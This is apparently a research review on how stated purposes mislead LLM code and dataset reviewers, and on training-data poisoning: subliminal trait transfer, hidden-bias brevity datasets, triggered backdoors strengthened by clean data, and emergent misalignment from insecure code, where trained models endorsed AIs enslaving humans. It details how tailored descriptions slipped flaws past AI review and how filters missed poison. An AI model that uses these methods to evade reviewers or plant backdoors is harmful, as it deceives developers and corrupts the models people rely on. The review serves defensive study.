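Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a model trusts its notes, because a model that flags nearly everything has no room to respond to an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions
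- Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions
- Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Here P(safe | false assurance) is the share of functions the model labels safe when given a false assurance, and the other terms work the same way. If a model followed both kinds of note equally, the asymmetry would be zero. The researchers wrote down their prediction and method before running the seven additional models, and found an average asymmetry of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

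This differs from the volume-knob pattern, and the type of cue may explain why. A model cannot check an author's seniority against the code, so that cue can do little more than raise or lower its suspicion. Models can check claims about a particular line, and they did this much more often when the claims were alarming.

The result supports the third step of the argument about cover purposes, that reviewers look less closely at content that fits what they expect. The support is indirect because a model's written answer may not show everything that influenced its verdict. The effect also varied. kimi-k2.6 flagged almost every function, and neither kind of falsehood changed its verdicts much. False assurances seemed to have no effect on qwen-plus on one set of functions, but lowered its detection by 11 points on another.

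Liu and Gao relate their findings to research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated aid's mistakes and overlook problems it didn't flag. People and models may make the same error for different reasons, so the similarity doesn't prove that a human reviewer would respond to these notes the same way.

### Reassurance that did not work

Not every reassuring description sways a model. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested how comments, the notes programmers write inside their code, affect eight models' reviews of 100 short pieces of vulnerable code. Each piece kept the same code in every version, but some versions had no comments, some had accurate ones, and others had comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code.

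Comments written to hide the vulnerability changed detection rates by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This was true of the five commercial models, which found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities when there were no comments, and of three open models, which found 53% to 72%. Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions on 30 of the samples, and they did no better.

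With only 100 samples, Thornton's study can rule out a collapse like GPT-4o-mini's but not a loss of a few points. Thornton also wrote all the samples, each with a single vulnerability that standard analysis tools could find. Shahriar and colleagues found that cues had the least effect on flaws with recognisable patterns. Every sample was vulnerable, so the main experiment could not show whether comments changed the false-alarm rate.

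Alexopoulos and colleagues obtained a similar result in more realistic conditions. They took 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 software projects, undid the fixes, and submitted the changes to private copies of the projects' automated review systems, which used either Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code or the specialised review service CodeRabbit. When the description only listed the changed files, the systems rejected 29 of the 33 changes.

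Crude reassurance did not help the changes pass. In 264 tests, the researchers added standard claims, such as that an expert had written the code or that it was correct. These claims did better than the bare description in only one case, and that change failed all five times when the researchers repeated the review. Some claims aroused suspicion. One reviewer wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". One change that had passed with a bare description failed when the researchers added a claim that it introduced a protection, because the reviewer noticed that the code removed a protection.

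In that last case, the stated purpose worked against the attacker. Descriptions that the researchers tailored to each change were far more effective and got 32 of the 33 changes past review.

These results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the reassurance appeared in a different place. Thornton put it in the submission, as did Alexopoulos and colleagues in their tests of crude claims. In the experiments with five framings, with author and task cues, and with analysers' notes, it was in the reviewer's instructions or accompanying background information. Models may discount a contributor's praise of their own work more than the same statement from the person who set the task. The source cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the tailored descriptions were also part of the submission and nearly all of them worked. The studies also used different code, models and wording,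 and none of them varied only the source.

If the source matters, how a dataset reviewer passes on the supplier's description could matter too. "The supplier says that this dataset teaches politeness" leaves the claim open to doubt, while "Review this politeness dataset" treats it as settled and makes it part of the reviewer's own instructions. Attributing the claim takes little effort, although there is no direct evidence yet that it helps.

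### Hiding the description

The simplest remedy for a misleading description is to remove it. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the 32 changes that had passed with tailored descriptions. When they deleted the main description, the review systems no longer approved 16. When they also deleted the comments and commit messages, the systems caught another 12. The remaining four had already passed with only a bare description, so misleading text could not explain why the systems had missed them.

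Hiding a misleading description only restores a reviewer's usual ability to find flaws, which may not be enough, as those four cases show. The researchers traced three of them to a serious bug in CodeRabbit, and when they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes. The fourth vulnerability affected only a configuration that the software's developers advise against.

Deleting the main description was enough in 12 of 17 cases with Claude Code but in only 4 of 15 with CodeRabbit. A dataset's purpose can also appear outside its card, such as in the file name, the column headings, a message from the supplier or the examples themselves, so hiding only the card might leave most of the framing in place.

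Hiding text also removes honest information. Thornton found that deleting comments made weaker models miss more vulnerabilities, because accurate comments had been helping them. The loss could be greater with datasets, since a reviewer who hasn't seen the description cannot notice that the data contradicts it. One compromise is to review the data twice, first without the description and then with it, and investigate any disagreement between the two reviews. The first review would be harder to sway, and the second would still allow the reviewer to check the data against the description.

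The closest evidence for this order comes from Liu and Gao, who had a model reach a verdict before seeing any notes and then reconsider it after reading them. This made true notes more useful, but it raised detection by only five points when the notes were false, so it would be unwise to let the second review overrule the first. If the reviewer found a problem without the description, nobody should dismiss it unless something in the data explains it.

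### Checking each claim separately

Another remedy is to keep the description but have the reviewer verify each statement in it. Liu and Gao tried several ways of doing this, and their results suggest that it is risky to trust a clever instruction too soon.

The researchers first rewrote each assurance as a claim that the model still had to check. On the first set of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had compared four approaches on one set and picked the best, so part of its apparent success was probably luck. Anyone who tries several sets of instructions for an LLM judge and keeps the highest-scoring one can make the same mistake. Testing the chosen instructions on data not used to choose them guards against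 this.

Printing the relevant line of code beside each claim did not help either, even though the line contradicted the false claims. The models used this evidence only when someone asked them to.

Moving the check into a separate step worked better. The researchers first asked the model to compare every claim with the code and decide whether the code confirmed it, refuted it or left it unclear. They then asked for a verdict on the function, listing the refuted claims as contradicted by the code. In a preplanned test on functions they had not used before, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true.

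The gain was less certain for qwen-plus, the only other model in that test. Its detection rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been due to chance, and it found slightly fewer vulnerabilities when the notes were true. Separate checking also takes twice as many model calls, which would be expensive for a large dataset.

In the development tests, showing the refuted claims produced a gain of 13 points, compared with 6 for silently removing them. A dataset reviewer might do the same by giving whoever makes the final decision a note such as "the card says that all answers are under 20 words, but 340 are longer" (the number is invented). This gives the next reviewer a specific contradiction to explain, whereas a corrected card would hide the fact that the supplier had made a false statement.

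Thornton also tested warnings from a static analyser, another source of information that does not depend on the contributor. Giving the models these warnings raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 47% of the vulnerabilities they had originally missed. This is compatible with the finding that an analyser's notes can mislead a model, because Liu and Gao found that models tend to check warnings. Liu and Gao conclude that an analyser's guarantees need more checking than its warnings. For datasets, this would mean that telling a judge "this filter flagged these 50 examples" is safer than telling it "this dataset has passed the filter".

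This remedy works only for claims the reviewer can check against something. A reviewer cannot confirm from the data that a supplier had no other aim, so the remedy would not expose an incomplete statement of purpose like the one for the brevity dataset.

### The missing experiment on datasets

No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same dataset under different descriptions and measured how much poison they found. The effect of a dataset's stated purpose on its reviewers is therefore still a reasonable guess based on work with code.

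The analogy is weakest when the poison has no visible defect. In all of these experiments, the flaw was in the code under review, and a careful expert could have pointed to it. Clean-label poison may have no such flaw for a description to hide, so an experiment that used only this kind might find no framing effect even if descriptions influence reviewers in easier cases. A useful experiment would need some poison that reviewers can recognise and some that they usually miss.

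It would also need clean datasets with the same descriptions. Without them, nobody could tell whether a description had made reviewers worse at spotting problems or just less willing to flag anything. Either could explain GPT-4o-mini's fall from 97.2% to 3.6%. Asking reviewers what was wrong, not just whether something was, would help separate real discoveries from lucky guesses.

The experiment would also need human reviewers. The studies of people changed the instructions they were given, while the studies of reassurance tested only models. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that people would have found their misleading descriptions suspicious, but they did not test this. The effect of a plausible description on a person checking training data is therefore even less certain than its effect on an LLM judge.

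## Datasets that do what they say and something else

The brevity dataset does teach brevity, and each answer in it is acceptable by itself, but a model trained on it comes to favour the United Kingdom. Someone who distrusted the stated purpose and read every example might still find nothing objectionable.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Draganov and colleagues built on subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study in 2026, as Hughes reported in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers, then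 fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on what remained. The student developed a preference for owls.

The supplier could have truthfully described every example in this dataset as a list of numbers. Scientific American reported that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected the filtering had missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers could not identify which trait they came from better than chance.

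Chatbots are rarely trained on lists of numbers like those in the *Nature* paper, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same result with paraphrases, which are common in training data. The researchers kept only paraphrases that were faithful to the original text. Student models trained on paraphrases by a teacher model that preferred dolphins became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the text was about something else, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted the preference. A reviewer could have confirmed that the paraphrases were accurate without detecting the teacher's preference.

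At first, the danger seemed limited to cases where teacher and student had the same base, meaning the pretrained model they started from. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of this skill to students with the same base through answers that had nothing to do with letters or spelling, raising their accuracy by up to 32.5 percentage points. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a similar student whose teacher lacked the skill. The student that scored 9.5% reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting, so it was able to learn the task.

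Later experiments found exceptions, but most were small. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models and measured the probability each student gave to the teacher's favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students gave it a higher probability than every comparison student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. When the two models had the same design but different starting parameters and training data order, 19% did. Among those students, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and 0.8 points when they were different.

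The poisoning in the brevity datasets also affected models unrelated to the one that generated the data, so a developer can't rely on avoiding the output of related models to remove most of the risk.

### How the filters did

Draganov and colleagues made brevity datasets that favoured four subjects: the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. They trained models from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI on these datasets. As a baseline, they removed a random 10% of each dataset before training. Under this baseline, when asked for its favourite country, religion or leader, GPT-4.1 named the planted subject in 33% to 80% of its answers. Models trained on a clean brevity dataset almost never did.

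The researchers then tried filters that had worked on an older kind of poison, in which a strange word served as the trigger.

| Check | Older poison caught | Clean brevity examples flagged | Poisoned brevity examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency filter | 100% | 3.6% | 4.1% to 5.1% |
| Same filter, tuned with a clean copy of the dataset | – | – | 4.3% to 5.4% |
| LLM judge looking for suspicious themes | 100% | 7.8% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
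| LLM judge told about the attack and its subject | – | – | 1.4% to 5.8% |

The judge that looked for suspicious themes flagged more of the clean dataset than of any poisoned one. The bias triggered neither the judge nor the word filter. The judge's few flags were mostly for answers that suggested bad behaviour in general, and the word filter flagged things like code formatting.

The fully informed judge matters most for the argument about cover purposes. It had been told that brevity was not the only purpose, so the stated purpose could not have misled it, yet it missed at least 94% of the examples. Such a briefing helps when each example contains something to recognise. Draganov and colleagues gave a similar briefing to a judge reviewing two other covert attacks, which encoded information in answers to harmless multiple-choice questions, and it caught every poisoned example with no false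 alarms.

In the earlier formula, *r*, the chance of recognising a bad item, was close to zero even before anyone's expectations could lower it. The stated purpose may still have made the data harder to judge, whatever the reviewer believed, because it called for short answers, which leave little room for a bias to show.

Removing the flagged examples made little difference. After the informed judge had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% after random removal. Having another model paraphrase every answer was more effective for Reagan, reducing the rate in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from these defences marginal, which seems too pessimistic about Reagan, although a developer would hardly accept a model that still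 named him about a quarter of the time.

Filters can also miss poisoned data that causes more serious harm than a biased opinion. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

### Questioning the trained model

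In the simple version of the attack, the bias was much easier to detect in the trained model than in its training data, because direct questions prompted the model to express it. To audit the models after training, the researchers asked them plain questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and used GPT-5 to check whether something was off about the answers. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the tests of models trained to favour Reagan and 30% of the tests of a clean model.

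One such test can't show that a model is poisoned, because its false-alarm rate is 30%. If one in ten of the models under review were poisoned, only about 27% of the flagged models would actually be poisoned. An auditor would also need to compare the answers with those of a similar model trained on trusted data, or check whether the odd answers kept naming the same subject.

The other audits were less useful. The automated tool Petri gave the poisoned models nearly the same scores as the clean one. Pre-fill tests, in which the auditor writes the start of an answer and the model continues it, gave mixed results.

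Draganov and colleagues also made a conditional version, a backdoor that made the model favour one religion when a question mentioned a certain politician. Direct questioning and pre-fill tests were much worse at detecting it, as expected when ordinary questions rarely contain the trigger.

Mentioning the politician's country also made the model more likely to name the religion, though less so than mentioning the politician, the intended trigger. Unrelated topics had less effect than either. An auditor who tests a wide range of topics might therefore notice part of a planted behaviour without guessing the exact trigger.

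### How far the result reaches

Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the conditional one was half poisoned. The share of poisoned examples mattered for this attack, so a few hundred in a large mixture might have no effect. The results therefore apply best when one supplier provides the whole dataset, which is also when reviewers depend most on that supplier's description.

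The strength of the effect was hard to predict. The researchers tried 30 public figures, and training produced the bias for many but not all of them. It did so for more of them in larger models. When three further models were trained on the same Reagan dataset, one named him in 6% of its answers, another in 74% and the third in 96%. The model with the highest rate for Reagan had the lowest for Catholicism, 12%. A reviewer who tried the Reagan dataset on the model with the 6% rate might reasonably have dismissed the result as a quirk.

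Draganov and colleagues planted only simple preferences and did not try to plant more complicated traits, such as worse programming. They had the resources to run significance tests only on results pooled across many training runs.

The researchers also did not formally test human reviewers. The examples looked harmless to them, but that is weak evidence because they had already filtered out everything they could detect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues later found that the data contains subtle traces of the preference, which LLM judges and people can often identify by reading it. In late November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *GhostBusters* presented a method that identifies the planted trait in these datasets without advance information about what it is.

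### Evidence spread over many examples

These later findings are compatible with the failure of the filters, because it is harder to tell whether one answer is poisoned than to tell what thousands of answers have in common. "Charlotte Brontë" is the right answer to a question about who wrote *Jane Eyre*, whatever the teacher's bias about Britain. But small preferences in wording or choice of examples can add up across a whole dataset.

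A check that is nearly useless for choosing which examples to delete might still be good enough to reject a whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell whether an answer came from the clean dataset or one of the four poisoned ones. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and using it as a filter stopped only one of the four attacks. But suppose it labels 1,000 answers from a single poisoned dataset, gets about 30% right, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the four other options. It would choose the correct dataset about 300 times and each of the others about 175 times, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so even, and a reviewer would not normally have labelled poisoned examples to train on.

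Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, take this approach without labelled poison. Their method, SALVE, searches for a written instruction that would best explain the answers in a dataset. If *x* is a prompt, *y* its answer and *s* a possible instruction, SALVE looks for the *s* that gives the highest average value of

log P(*y* | *x*, *s*),

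where P is the probability that the original model would write that answer after reading that instruction and prompt. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, only the instruction that the teacher actually received achieves the highest value. No search can try every possible instruction, so in practice SALVE finds one with a similar meaning.

When given lists of numbers from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, SALVE produced an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. One earlier method named it in 7, and seven others never did. SALVE also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student model's behaviour, so a reviewer could find a hidden instruction even when a trial training run looked normal.

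A reviewer could treat the stated purpose as one candidate for the instruction *s* and check whether another instruction explains the data better. For the brevity dataset, "be brief" would explain much of the data, and "be brief and favour the United Kingdom" should explain slightly more. It is uncertain whether SALVE could find such a small improvement, because the main tests used numbers and relied on the same model that wrote them. A reviewer may not know which model wrote a stranger's dataset.

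*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another method that needs no advance knowledge of the trait, but tests it on only one model and on no conditional traits. The conditional version of the brevity dataset would be a natural next test.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about how unrelated data carries a trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, summarise two early proposals. Zur and colleagues suggested that models link some words by accident, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred when they trained students without those linked numbers. They traced the transfer to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

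Blank and colleagues offer a more general account based on steering vectors, which are fixed patterns that push a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. They found that an instruction to love cats affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that the student learns a similar vector while learning to imitate the teacher's numbers. When they cancelled the vector inside the teacher as it generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Their account would also explain why the effect rarely passes between different models, since each represents ideas differently.

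Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters, and it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training.

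Feng and colleagues dispute the first of these findings. They trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with the smallest version of LoRA named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. Nief and colleagues had also found no transfer when they trained all the parameters, but they had found little with the smallest versions of LoRA either. Feng and colleagues think this was because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, for every version of LoRA. With 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA too. The training method seems to affect how much data the transfer needs, and Nief and colleagues had used too little to see it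 when they trained all the parameters.

This work on numbers does not fully explain how the brevity datasets affected models from several unrelated families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from the text they all read in pretraining, so they link a given phrasing to the same subject. Two observations support this. The bias often survived paraphrasing, and transferred better through open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more choice about what to write. Feng and colleagues report that two follow-up studies also attribute the transfer between models to subtle traces of meaning.

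When Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector to produce biased answers, the resulting datasets changed student models less than the original datasets had, even though the answers now expressed the bias openly. The researchers describe this result as confusing.

The disagreement matters to reviewers because each explanation suggests a different defence. If the signal consists of one model's accidental habits, people are unlikely to spot it by reading, but training a model with a different base should remove most of the danger. If it consists of associations that many models share, changing the base model will not help much, but careful readers and other models have some chance of noticing it. The evidence so far favours accidental habits for the lists of numbers and shared associations for the brevity datasets. A reviewer with a dataset of ordinary text should probably prepare for shared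 associations and not rely on a different base model for protection.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that, whatever the mechanism, anyone auditing model-written data should consider how developers will train on it, because the same data can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another. Guo and colleagues' experiments with harmless examples likewise suggested that the training method matters, although LoRA reduced the harm from a small dataset in their experiments and strengthened the transfer in Feng and colleagues'.

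### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

The effect of a dataset can also depend on what else is in the training mix. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Many people would expect clean data to weaken a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues had found that it made little difference.

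In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning*, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned one particular name. The lists contained no German, and a student trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, and trained a new student on the combined set. This student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none of the others. Extra training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no such effect, so longer training cannot explain the change.

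The researchers found the same pattern outside subliminal learning. In one test, a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) encouraged a model to game the way its work was graded, and the poisoned examples showed it doing so. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that system prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was higher, at 15.7%. The rate did not rise under a normal system prompt. In another test, clean pictures of handwritten digits raised the success rate of an image backdoor on previously unaffected digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

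Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, a formula that predicts an outcome by giving each feature of an example a weight. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). They always occur together, so the poisoned data can't show which one goes with German. Training discourages large changes to the model, and the task is a much bigger part of each example than the name, so the smallest change that produces German links it to the task. The student therefore answers in English in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers.

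Clean examples contain the task without the name, and their answers come from a model that was not told to use German. They rule out the task as the cause of the German, so the model being trained learns to associate German with the name. After training, mentioning the name in any conversation can make that model respond in German.

The model predicts the fraction *L* of the teacher's trait that a student will show when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation:

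L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *c* is much larger than *a*.

With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean data is completely unrelated (*q* = 0), the figure stays at 3% however much is added. This matches the experiment with numbers, in which the student never answered in German when general questions and answers from Alpaca replaced all the clean lists.

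The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but the researchers treat it as a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why one model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples alone once it had about 50,000 of them. It also leaves out the effect of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which was large in some tests.

### Testing suspect data on its own

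Poison can go undetected when a developer tests a suspect dataset by training a small model on it alone before adding it to other data, even though undiluted poison might be expected to have the greatest effect. In the German experiment, this test would have found nothing wrong with the 5,000 lists that later produced a working backdoor.

For a more informative test, the developer would train one model on the mixture it plans to use and another on the same mixture without the suspect dataset, then compare the two. Adding whatever general data is at hand may not be enough, as the Alpaca result shows. The developer would also need to repeat the comparison when the mixture changes substantially, since a dataset that was harmless in one mixture may be harmful in another. This makes the test expensive, so a developer might reserve it for datasets from suppliers it has little reason to trust.

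The test questions matter as much as the training mixture. A reviewer could look for features that are common in the suspect dataset but rare elsewhere, such as a name, a template or a system prompt, and include them in some of the questions. An approximate match may be enough to raise suspicion. In the experiment with gamed grading, a system prompt that resembled the original produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

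Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before combining data from several sources. In the German experiment, deleting the names from every example reduced German answers to zero in all nine settings they tried. They have not tested whether this defends against poison when the reviewer does not know the trigger. Features that the stated purpose does not need, like the user's name in a list of numbers, should be easiest to remove. A topic or writing style would be harder to remove, because the dataset may be meant to teach it.

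It is not yet clear how common the problem is outside these experiments. They used two small language models, of about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and an even smaller image classifier, with data the researchers built themselves. Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA, and none involved pretraining. Testing a dataset alone can still reveal poison that works on its own, as Draganov and colleagues' mostly did. A developer therefore has good reason to run both tests and reject data that fails either.

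## When the data itself gives a reason

Developers do not normally train a model on a dataset's card, so a purpose stated there affects only the people and LLM judges who read it. But sometimes the training examples contain a purpose, as when a prompt explains why the user wants a particular answer. The model then learns to give that answer in response to the whole prompt, including the explanation.

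Suppose every recipe in a cooking dataset calls for ten times too much salt. If the dataset card explains that the recipes are for a spot-the-mistake quiz, reviewers may relax, but the model will still learn to write recipes with too much salt. If each prompt instead asks for a faulty recipe to use in a quiz, the model may learn to write bad recipes only on request.

### The same code with and without a reason

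Jan Betley and colleagues tested this difference with insecure code, in a study published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that it didn't mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study, Evans gave examples of answers that included support for AIs enslaving humans, admiration for the Nazis and dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and according to Nature Asia they also found it in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

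They trained further models on two control datasets. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, summarise the results:

| What users asked for | What the assistant wrote | GPT-4o's misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Insecure code, with no warning | 20% |
| Insecure code, for a legitimate reason | The same insecure code | Almost none |
| Ordinary code | Secure code | Almost none |

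The first two datasets contain identical answers, so the difference must come from the prompts. A tool that scans code for flaws would treat them alike. A reviewer who searched the prompts for suspicious requests would flag the second dataset, which did far less harm, and might pass the first.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that Qi et al. and Guo et al. found after harmless training. Evans reported that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

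### Learning a character from its answers

The leading explanation is that training on an answer makes a model more like the kind of assistant that would give it. An honest programmer seldom hides a flaw in a beginner's code, but a malicious one might do so often. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the prompt matters:

odds of malice after seeing the answer = odds before × P(answer | malicious, prompt) / P(answer | honest, prompt)

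Suppose that when a user hasn't asked for insecure code, a malicious assistant would write it half the time and an honest one 1% of the time (both numbers are invented). A single insecure example then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for insecure code to show a class, either assistant would probably write it, so the example barely changes the odds.

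Training does not literally perform this calculation. In Evans's account, the insecure answers are unlikely to come from a well-behaved assistant and more likely to come from a malicious one, so each training step shifts the model slightly towards malice, and no example in the dataset shifts it back.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad data. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made 57% of answers misaligned in one set of tests, and weakening it in the models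 trained on bad data suppressed their misalignment.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be, but a single evil character is too simple a description. Nine other features could also make the model misaligned, and several were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers would find harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice.

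A model could fit the insecure code by writing bad code and behaving well otherwise. Soligo and colleagues investigated why this does not happen, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises their finding that a broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn. Hao and Andrews (2026) write in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* that the broad change also fits the narrow training data better.

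In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. The study compared the two datasets with identical insecure code and found that they would push a model's parameters in different directions. This fits the idea that the stated reason changes what the model learns, although any change to a prompt would alter the push somewhat. Erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Evans reported the same misalignment in base models, which have no safety training to erode, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o not trained to refuse harmful requests.

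### Requesting the behaviour openly

If a reason in the prompt can limit the harm, developers might add one deliberately. Two groups proposed this in October 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. The developer adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. They then trained a model on the insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code.

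Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour. An instruction with similar wording that did not mention flawed code gave no protection, so the instruction's meaning mattered. Tan and colleagues think the legitimate reasons in Betley and colleagues' control dataset worked in much the same way.

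The technique also weakened a backdoor. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure examples with a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. They greatly reduced the backdoor's effect with an instruction stating that the assistant misbehaved when a prompt contained something unusual. The instruction did not name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that did not mention a trigger helped much less. A developer with a suspect dataset would therefore need a fairly good idea of what kind of poison it might contain.

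In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings with little loss of useful abilities. Instructions worked better if they strongly produced the behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation instructions often fail to do this, possibly because the original model refuses them.

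When the technique works, the reduction can be large. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, the technique cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic achieved a 75% to 90% reduction during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. They also report that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

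### Behaviour that comes back

A stated reason can also confine misalignment to certain contexts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate reasons. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, including the claim of a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code.

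GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. When its training data gave no reason, its rate rose from 20% to 65% if questions resembled coding tasks. The stated reason therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm in GPT-4o, while in GPT-4.1 it also hid some of the harm that remained.

Inoculated models have a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that a harmless instruction, such as one to seek the truth, could make a model inoculated against insecure code give misaligned answers, though it did not affect the original model.

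Another dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers to personal questions, such as the name of a favourite composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those 90. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most training runs, but adding the inoculation instruction back raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the persona back. The effect varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction produced far fewer unexpected results.

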